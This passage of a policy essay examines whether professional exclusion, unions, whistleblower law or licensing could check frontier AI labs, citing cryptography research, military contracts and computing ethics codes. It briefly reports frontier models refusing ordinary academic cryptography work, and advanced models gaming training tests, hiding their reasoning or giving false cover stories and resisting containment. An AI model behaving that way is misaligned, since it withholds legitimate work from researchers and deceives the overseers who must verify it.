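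Anthropic at first followed this custom. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that outsiders can easily verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours, but that experts need to check the AES result. Green welcomed the timing because the world was choosing new standards and wanted to know which ones would hold (quoted in Willison, 2026).

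Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet while testing models they had not yet released. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government, which mentioned them in a public announcement on 2 December. In a joint statement three days later, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

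Reports differ on what the government had asked for. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether they all paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports and said that its work with the labs was meant to protect them from foreign spies (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

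There was probably a pause of some kind. Several news organisations reported one, and although the NSA denies slowing anything down, a company could have stopped work voluntarily. If there was a pause, the NSA obtained more in private, without any public order, than mathematicians had obtained with thousands of signatures. It could offer the labs help with a problem they took seriously, and it belonged to a government that had already held back some of their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

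### What cryptographers want

The cryptographers who have spoken out mostly support careful disclosure and oppose slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of the field. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that researchers should give the people who run a vulnerable system time to fix it before publishing an attack. But a pause in one country would not stop rivals elsewhere from making the same discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument is standard in the field.

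Others hold positions close to hers. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat but thinks the field should not dismiss what AI has found. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts believe controls on research would harm national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

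Cryptographers seem to share a norm about disclosing attacks, but it doesn't cover the research itself. They might well shun a colleague who published a working attack on the world's banks without warning anyone, but they are very unlikely to shun one who used AI to look for that attack, since looking for attacks is their job. A campaigner who wanted them to stop such research would be asking them to punish what they regard as good practice. Exclusion can enforce only the norms a profession holds, and experts in a dangerous subject may be more attached to open research than the public would like.

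AI labs have started to set rules for cryptographers. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that in December Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The ban also covers customers Anthropic has already vetted for security work. The company conceded that the safeguards might block some legitimate research, including the design of new cryptography and parts of number theory, but expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on one of its model lines.

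That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because cryptographers make up such a small share of Claude's users that a rule could block much of their work and barely affect the total. Grubbs, a cryptographer, had heard from colleagues that frontier models were refusing to help them with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but worries that large companies will negotiate exceptions while universities and small firms can't, and that some academics will join the labs and do their research in secret.

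Here a company is shutting members of a profession out of a research tool under a norm it wrote, and biologists are in a similar position. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues for caution because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also acknowledges that the same knowledge can lead to medicines, such as a blood pressure drug developed from snake venom. Someone has to weigh those two facts for each kind of request, and at present a company does. The excluded scientists can use a rival's model or work without one, but their alternatives get worse if the other labs adopt the same rule.

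Reuters reports that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and whether to insist on seeing significant findings first. A clearance requirement would resemble a licence, since people without one could not do the work, but it would select researchers for loyalty and background rather than professional conduct. According to one source, some foreign cryptographers could have their own results classified and be forbidden to read them. Geo News adds that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that Reuters could not determine which agency would enforce the proposed rules.

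### Should the labs judge their own case?

The labs have a good claim to set the norms, because they know things nobody else does. Their researchers knew about the new weaknesses in cryptography well before the US government announced the discoveries on 2 December. MCNAIR could review Anthropic's biology verdict only from what Anthropic had published. VandeHei writes that, even within the federal government, only the NSA has the staff and skills to test the top models properly. A professional committee that met a few times a year would struggle to write a sensible threshold for a model it had never used.

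The labs have also published results that were bad for business. While preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI declared that its model had reached a critical threshold. Anthropic wrote that one of its models could significantly help people trying to build weapons if released without safeguards. Anthropic also brought in the evaluation group METR to test whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, and METR's findings were consistent with the company's.

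But the labs are judging their own case. Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 19 November, the same month it judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. A different verdict might have delayed a product or alarmed investors. No evidence shows that this influenced the result, and a company that wanted to deceive investors would hardly have called earlier verdicts uncertain. But outsiders can't check. Axios reports that even inside the labs, many employees doubt that the strongest models can be released safely. Frontier labs also write their own rules, so they don't need a professional association to bend its rules for them, as the American Psychological Association had to do for the Defense Department.

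The people who know the most about an AI system don't have to be the ones who judge whether it is acceptable. A hospital knows far more about its surgeons than a medical board does, so the law requires the hospital to report serious restrictions on them to others who can act. A lab could similarly run the tests and give the full results to an independent body, which would decide whether a threshold had been crossed. The Illinois audits may be a step towards this, depending on what the auditors get to see.

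Such an arrangement would also make it easier to find a norm that researchers share. They disagree about whether frontier AI is too dangerous to build, and an engineer who thinks it is safe will not accept punishment for building it. But most would probably agree that nobody should falsify or hide the results of a safety test.

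## Whether AI companies need the people a profession could exclude

Suppose AI researchers agreed that nobody should hide the results of a safety test, and shut out colleagues who did. A company that hid results would have to stop only if it needed researchers who cared about their colleagues' judgement and couldn't replace them with people who didn't. Unlike the psychologists at Guantánamo, researchers at frontier labs have no licence to lose, so any power their profession has over their employers comes from how hard they are to replace.

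### How scarce AI researchers are

A few researchers can get enormous pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, accused Altman of exaggerating and said that only a small number of leadership jobs came with such offers. Researchers also often move between rivals. In a 2025 report on hiring, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years later, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

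Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has not laid anyone off in years and that its human resources team worries a great deal about people leaving. But some employees matter far more than others. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes a campaign to keep Google from signing a military AI contract. Turner, a research scientist there at the time, judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten stars might be enough, or even just the chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean left in August 2026 to launch a startup with colleagues, after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had tried over several meetings to keep the group.

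Scarcity also makes it easier for a researcher to find another job, since a rival lab will gladly hire a star whom academics have shunned. So scarce researchers can pressure a company if they want to, but their profession would struggle to make them.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff have used this pressure successfully once. In 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After reporters revealed the contract in March 2018, almost 4,000 of the 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). About a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June Google told staff that it would finish the work by March 2019 and not renew the contract.

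Google gave up more than it had admitted. Its executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. A company that cares only about money should give way when

n × c > V

where n is the number of people who will leave, c is the cost of losing each of them, and V is the value of the work. If the dozen who resigned had been Google's only concern, each would have had to be worth $750,000 to the company to outweigh the $9 million contract. To outweigh a single year of the expected revenue, each would have had to be worth about $21 million. Google would have kept only part of that revenue as profit, but twelve resignations still seem too few to explain the decision. Its managers were probably more worried that some of the 4,000 would follow, or that new recruits would stay away.

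The victory was narrow from the start because Google did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts. Later that month Pichai did publish a pledge not to develop AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. Google did not need anyone outside the company to agree before removing the pledge. It did so in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported, and said that it needed to support the national security of democracies.

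### What staff protests have won since

Microsoft is the strongest recent case. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military, after a review found that the unit was using them to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Employees had protested for months, and about a dozen were fired or arrested, The New Arab reports. It is unclear how much the protests influenced the decision. In an update for staff, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that the company said it could not access. The surveillance may have continued, because intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

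Google's staff had less success in 2026. That February, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the Pentagon's pressure. At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

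In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. The contract says the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety settings if the government asks.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) gives several reasons the protest failed. OpenAI and others had already accepted similar terms, so Google could point out that it was not alone. After Maven, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used to organise, and in 2026 it announced so little about the deal that some employees didn't know about it. Layoffs across the industry had also made people more cautious.

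The protests still had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and because some of its leading researchers had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Google also withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it isn't clear that staff pressure played any part.

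DeepMind's London staff want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds. In May they began a campaign that would create the first union at a frontier lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the unions asked a government committee in November to trigger a ballot. DeepMind argues that the staff could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. It has a point, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more, so a union could win the ballot and still not get a right to refuse projects.

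### How refusal differs from exclusion

Staff who refuse to work on a project deprive the company of work it needs. When outsiders exclude a researcher, they take away something the researcher wants, which hurts the company only if the researcher then leaves or demands a change. Staff also know what the company is building, which outsiders usually learn from journalists. But staff risk their jobs by refusing, and many own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down.

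Exclusion could make refusal easier. An engineer who would lose colleagues' respect by joining a project can give a manager a good reason for refusing, and the manager knows that any replacement would face the same loss. Exclusion requires a professional body willing to act, but Turner found none.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a society founded in 2024, was meeting in Paris in February 2026 when the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic became public. Its best-known leader, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, told the meeting that the society would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. A show of hands was nearly unanimous. According to Turner, the society then neither polled its members nor made a statement. Its interim director said, among other reasons, that it needed more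 time and wasn't sure which principle to cite. This is one disappointed campaigner's account, and a young society may sensibly avoid a fight with the US government. Still, if the society couldn't agree on a public statement in two months, it is far from ready to expel members.

A profession would even have had a written norm to enforce. In 2018 Dean and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, were among more than 5,000 people who pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Both stayed in their jobs when Google signed its deal. It is debatable whether staying broke the pledge, because the contract discourages such weapons but doesn't forbid them. The people deciding whether to expel them would have had to settle that question, probably without seeing the classified work.

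### Staff who think their own models are unsafe

Dissent inside the labs now extends beyond the military to the safety of the models themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been hard or even impossible to contain or control. Some of the sources think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

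OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Anonymous sources can't show how many employees agree with them. A better indication is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by name when it appeared in July. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement is probably the closest the labs' staff have come to a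 shared norm about danger. But the signatories do not promise to refuse any work, and they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the statement is hardly a threat to the people who run the labs.

A refusal to release a model would also not stop the research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an experimental model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for its own coding and other work.

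Some people have left AI companies. Fortune reports that Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, wrote that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another researcher, quoted by Fortune the same week, said more senior employees are more worried, but companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

### What the law protects

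California law now protects some of the people who report such fears. SB 53, the state law that made safety frameworks compulsory, forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer working to make models more capable may not be covered, even if they are the first to notice a problem.

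General employment law fills some of these gaps. California protects most employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Since Anthropic's listing in November, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected its staff if they report that the company is deceiving shareholders, for example about a model's risks. British law protects employees who report a danger to health or safety, and a contract can't remove that protection, though it is harder to get for someone who goes to the press.

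DeepMind's contract for researchers bars them for life from making negative comments about the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, published the contract after resigning over Google's military work. She explained her resignation to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change the clause for existing staff too, so her well-publicized resignation may have won everyone there more freedom to speak.

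These laws mainly protect people who disclose something. California also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, but most of the research that worries critics is lawful, and a researcher who declines a lawful project because it seems too dangerous generally has no such protection.

### When AI does the work

A company that can replace its staff with software has less reason to fear losing them. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

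In the condition above, this lowers c, the company's loss from each departure. When engineers wrote code by hand, a company lost months of unfinished work when one of them left. Engineers now increasingly direct and review what Claude writes, so those who stay can take over a departed colleague's projects by running more copies of the model.

The figures overstate how replaceable people are. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work, because deciding what to build can take longer than writing the code. Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast. OpenAI aims to have AI systems do a significant fraction of its research by 2028, according to SmarterX.

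For now, people still choose which questions to study, divide up computing power, and judge whether a result is real. They also have to catch models that cheat. Mills reports that as models improve, they get better at gaming the tests used to train them, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false "cover story" for it. A company can't safely leave this checking to the same models. If its reviewers walked out, it could still produce a lot of code, but it would know less about whether that code, or the next model, was safe.

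Automation probably leaves fewer people with power over a lab. A thousand engineers lose most of their ability to threaten the company, while the few dozen people who can supervise a large training run might keep or increase theirs. A professional body would have to influence those few, who are likely to be among the best paid and most committed to the project. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies claim that researchers too are replaceable.

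### When another country continues

Refusal by American and British researchers would not bind anyone in China. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep running and modifying it, whatever the researchers who made it decide later.

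If every Western lab stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers would probably match today's public models within months, but passing them might take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far stronger than their public ones, so the real gap is wider than three months. Chinese labs may also be relying on their rivals' progress. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, so developers who rely on it would have less to copy if the leaders stopped, though nobody knows how much that would slow them.

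The labs have an obvious interest in arguing that someone worse would take their place, but the argument has some merit. OpenAI took the Pentagon's work within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk starting one alone. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare. The biologists who paused in 1974 could wait because their competitors were waiting too, and AI researchers would need a similar assurance from China.

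### Should the profession shun cautious insiders?

Some of the people most worried about AI work at the labs. If academics shunned everyone employed there, these people would probably feel it most, because they care what others who share their fears think of them. They might leave, and the lab would replace them with people who worry less. Miller's description of the thick-skinned researchers who stayed in stigmatised fields suggests this danger is real. The danger is greatest for safety research, where a lab that loses its best reviewers may continue with worse ones.

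Critics reply that cautious employees make dangerous work respectable. A company can point to its safety team when it recruits idealistic graduates or reassures a regulator. Health professionals gave the CIA's interrogation programme respectability in much the same way.

Which side is right depends on whether cautious employees change what a company does. The evidence is mixed. Google left the drone contest after its ethics review, and Anthropic has delayed training for security reasons. But OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Turner's 25-page proposal for military contracts was also not adopted, even though Hassabis had sent it to senior staff for evaluation.

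A blanket boycott of lab employees seems likely to do more harm than good, because it would punish the person who tries to stop a reckless release as severely as the person who orders it. The complaint about respectability is more persuasive against a researcher who publicly vouches for a model's safety without having seen the full test results, or who stays silent when managers misreport them. A profession could exclude people for either without asking every safety researcher to resign.

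## Computing societies and proposals to license AI developers

A researcher who misreports a model's safety tests may already be breaking the rules of a professional association. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has more than 100,000 members across computing, and the smaller Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) specialises in AI. Both have codes of ethics and can expel members who break them, but they cannot stop an expelled member from working. Some reformers therefore want to require AI developers to hold a licence.

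### What the two codes require

ACM last rewrote its code of ethics in 2018, and AAAI adopted a similar code, adapted from ACM's, in January 2019. AAAI defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Members who cause harm by accident must undo or reduce it as far as possible. Those who build a system meant to cause harm must make sure the harm is ethically justified. A member who notices signs of a risk must report it, and may need to blow the whistle if leaders don't act.

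One clause comes close to addressing frontier AI. Under it, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. But a lab that keeps testing a model after release could reasonably claim to comply, however powerful the model is. The honesty clause is more definite. It treats deliberately false claims and falsified data as violations in themselves, so it would clearly cover a falsified safety result.

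ACM and AAAI handle complaints differently. The ACM column below describes ACM's procedure as of August 2022, and the AAAI column draws on AAAI's code and bylaws.

| | ACM | AAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Individuals, normally within 180 days | The code asks members who recognise a breach to consider reporting it |
| Who decides a contested case | The Council, or a panel of three Council members | The Executive Council |
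| Votes needed | Three-quarters of the whole Council, or two of the three panel members | Two-thirds of the whole Council, after a hearing |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | Expulsion |
| Other penalties | Admonishment, suspension, and bans from conferences, volunteering or publishing | Suspension and other disciplinary measures |

Two of ACM's rules would make it hard to pursue a complaint against someone at a frontier lab. After 180 days a complaint goes ahead only if the chair of the ethics committee agrees, and evidence about a secret project could easily take longer to emerge. ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in the conduct. A lab nearly always has a strong interest in its own employee's conduct, so ACM could leave the case to the company that ordered the work. Pope raised the same objection when the psychologists' association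 began sending complaints elsewhere.

### How ACM has used its powers

ACM received 5–10 complaints a year under its code of ethics, compared with about 100 a year about publishing, according to Communications of the ACM (2023), the association's magazine. Two to five of the ethics complaints each year fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate, although a table in the same article lists 5–10 investigations.

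The magazine describes one case in which ACM expelled a member for gross scientific misconduct after a years-long investigation. ACM also uncovered a ring of people who had colluded in peer review, but publicly named only one of them. It entered the others in a confidential database of sanctions and told some of their employers.

Conference organisers and editors search that database before they give someone a role. In its first year or so they searched it almost 400,000 times, and no search found anyone whom ACM had barred from the role in question. ACM took this as good evidence that people comply voluntarily. It at least suggests that offenders don't seek these roles when they expect a search to expose them. But the database works because ACM runs the conferences and journals. Only ACM's own authorised volunteers and executives may search it, so a frontier lab couldn't use it to check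 a researcher it was hiring.

Newer figures cover only publishing. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 82 new complaints in the 2025 financial year, of which 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review. The other six concerned conflicts of interest, harassment or coercion, and falsified research. Like the AI conferences, ACM punishes cheating severely. In the harshest example it gives, it barred someone for 25 years over a scheme in which conference organisers inserted citations of their own work into other people's papers. ACM investigates publishing misconduct only in its own publications, so a false statement in a company's safety report could reach it only as a complaint under the general code.

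### An experiment with ACM's code

A code could also work without punishing anyone, by changing what developers think is right. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on ACM's code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

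Everyone then read 11 dilemmas and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code chose to stay late, and so did 84% of those who hadn't. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals.

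The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others, but even a gap that large could have been due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics. Nobody faced a penalty, so the result is weak evidence about a code that an association enforces.

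A side finding is more encouraging for deterrence. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests would write similar software, while students who didn't mention it were more likely to be willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people learn more from a notorious case than from a list of principles. If so, other members learn much less when an association punishes someone confidentially.

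### The British register

BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, has about 70,000 members and awards "Chartered" status to those it judges competent. Its ethics group proposed in *Living with AI and emerging technologies* that everyone in a high-stakes technology role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics and competence. The group also wanted chief executives and boards to share responsibility for decisions about AI.

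BCS told UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, that a public register of technologists would reduce the risk of an AI version of the Post Office Horizon scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were wrongfully prosecuted (BCS, 2025) because faulty accounting software called Horizon made it look as though money was missing. Some went to prison. A register might have given an honest engineer a reason to speak up. But the prosecutions also depended on managers and lawyers who trusted the software's output, and the register would not have covered them.

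A 2023 BCS survey of 1,304 of its members offers some evidence that engineers need backing. It found that 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work in the previous year. Of those who answered a question about their employer's help, 41% had received none. Some of that group said they had left, or that their employers had disciplined them or threatened to dismiss them.

The register is weak because people can leave it and keep working. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* reported that BCS promised before the 2024 general election to revoke the Chartered status of any member found to have broken its code over Horizon. Graham Turner's *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be 'Struck Off' Like Doctors?* quotes BCS president Alastair Revell conceding that even then "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". Revell wanted the government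 to make Chartered status a licence to practise in areas such as AI. Engprax, a consultancy critical of BCS, reported that an engineer who had worked on Horizon was no longer Chartered and had probably let their BCS membership lapse. It asked whether BCS could discipline former members. James Mitchell had escaped the psychologists' association by resigning, and BCS members might be able to do the same.

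BCS has since looked for a way to make registration matter to employers. Its *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommended that the government require registration for all public-sector technology roles, including contractors. A company that wanted a government contract would then need registered people to lead the work. In a YouGov poll that BCS commissioned, 85% of 2,202 British adults agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a register. Few people would object to that in a survey, and the question didn't mention costs. BCS also has an interest in the answer because it keeps such a register.

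In April 2026 BCS went further and called for wider registration in private companies as well as the public sector. BCS's *Submission to the Business and Trade Committee Call for Evidence* (2026) asks Parliament to back registration for the people who design, deploy and manage AI systems. It does not specify what would happen to a company that employed unregistered people. The American state laws on frontier AI instead place their duties on companies.

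### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

The most detailed American licensing plan is Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks that regulators lack the expertise to control how companies build AI and that courts usually act too late. She would require the engineers themselves to hold a licence.

Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would first set up a federal licensing board, because AI products cross state borders. The board would have lay members as well as engineers. Its first task would be to decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks the definition must include training models, but would let the board decide whether it also covers collecting data or testing. Only people who build commercial products would need a licence. Researchers in laboratories and volunteers on open-source projects would be exempt, just as a doctor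 who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

The board and professional associations would then write the standards. Sharma wants the standards to be as detailed as the diagnostic manual American psychiatrists use, which thousands of experts helped prepare over six years. Universities would have to teach safety and ethics in AI degrees.

Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board about an engineer who fell short, and the board could impose penalties ranging from a fine to revoking the engineer's license. Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never been the company's customers. Courts would judge the engineer by "customary care", which is what competent members of the profession normally do, and other engineers would testify about it. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals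 do for doctors.

Sharma also presents the licence as protection for engineers in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an earlier and shorter version of her proposal. An engineer could refuse a manager's order to skip a safety check on the ground that skipping it would be malpractice. Inga Strümke, Marija Slavkovik and Vince Madai start from the same problem in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development and why we have to solve it* (2022), arguing that each developer has reasons to cut corners although everyone would gain if nobody did. For example, a developer who insists on another month of testing may lose a bonus while a colleague does the job without the extra testing. If every developer's licence depends on doing that testing, the employer gains nothing by turning to the colleague. Both proposals take medicine as their model, but Sharma adds a way for injured outsiders to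 seek compensation.

Judging frontier AI engineers by customary care could backfire. The labs write the most detailed safety rules, so an engineer who followed normal lab practice would have a good defence even if that practice was reckless. Insurance also weakens the threat of a lawsuit, because the insurer pays. Losing a licence is harder to insure against, so discipline is the more promising half of the plan.

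Sharma's evidence that boards will use such powers is thin. She mentions that several doctors lost their licences for spreading misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. That did happen, but Saver found no revocations for misinformation in the five most populous states.

The exemption for research is the larger problem. It depends on whether engineers are building something for the public, but a lab can train a dangerous model without planning to release it. Anthropic, for instance, used an unreleased model heavily for its own coding. Unless the board closed this gap, company researchers could work without a licence, much as manufacturers' engineers do under the industrial exemption.

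### One frontier model and 400 staff

Suppose 400 people at one company are working on a new frontier model. Some collect data, some write the training code, some run the computers and some test the result. A government could license this work in three ways.

| | Voluntary register | Licence for each engineer | Compulsory signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Nobody | Everyone who trains the model, perhaps 200 people | A few signatories, perhaps five people |
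| What a person loses by revocation | A title | The right to build commercial models | The right to sign |
| Whether the company can go ahead without that person | Yes | Yes, with other licensed staff | Only if another signatory agrees |

The third arrangement copies the engineer's seal. Most of the staff would need no licence, but the law would require a licensed person's signature before certain steps. Sensible choices would be the start of training, the first use of the finished model inside the company, and its release. The signatory would certify that the team had run the required tests and recorded every result, and that an outside body had a copy of the record. The signatory shouldn't certify that the model was safe, because nobody could do so honestly.

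Suppose the signatory refuses to sign after discovering that the team tested six times whether a model would help with biological weapons and kept only the most reassuring result. The company can correct the record or look for another signatory, who would also risk losing their licence. To discourage the company from shopping around, the law could require it to show the second signatory the first refusal and send a copy to the licensing board. Managers might want to dismiss the first signatory, but California protects employees who refuse to break the law, which would include refusing to certify a false record.

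Under a voluntary register, the same refusal would achieve much less. The company could ignore the signatory's advice and release the model, as Morton Thiokol's managers went ahead with the Challenger launch despite their engineer's warning.

The deterrence inequality shows how much the legal requirement adds. Like the first example, this one uses invented figures. A person would lose $3 million if exclusion ended their career, and a licensing board excludes 30% of the offenders it learns about.

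| | Voluntary register | Compulsory signature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, d | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of exclusion once detected, s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from exclusion, L | $3 million | $3 million |
| Share recovered elsewhere, r | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss | $9,000 | $288,000 |

The expected loss is 32 times larger, although the board is no stricter. Detection is four times as likely because an outside body holds the record. The remaining factor of eight comes from worse job options after exclusion. Someone removed from a voluntary register can do the same job for a rival, but no lab could accept a former signatory's signature. Former signatories could still find well-paid work as researchers, so the example assumes that they recover 60% of the loss.

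An expected loss of $288,000 would outweigh the $200,000 project in the earlier example, but it would not deter an executive whose shares might rise by $20 million on the day of release. The company therefore has to lose something too, and a fine of $1 million would be trivial for a frontier lab. Making the signature a condition of selling the model would be more effective, because the company would lose revenue every day it went without one.

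The company couldn't get around the signature requirement by giving the work to unlicensed staff or AI agents, since a licensed person would still have to sign. This gives the requirement a considerable advantage over licensing each engineer, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Training the model abroad wouldn't work either if the law required a signature for any model sold in the country. But the law wouldn't cover a company that both trained and used a model abroad. If the law exempted research, the company could also avoid the requirement by calling the project research.

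### Objections to a licence

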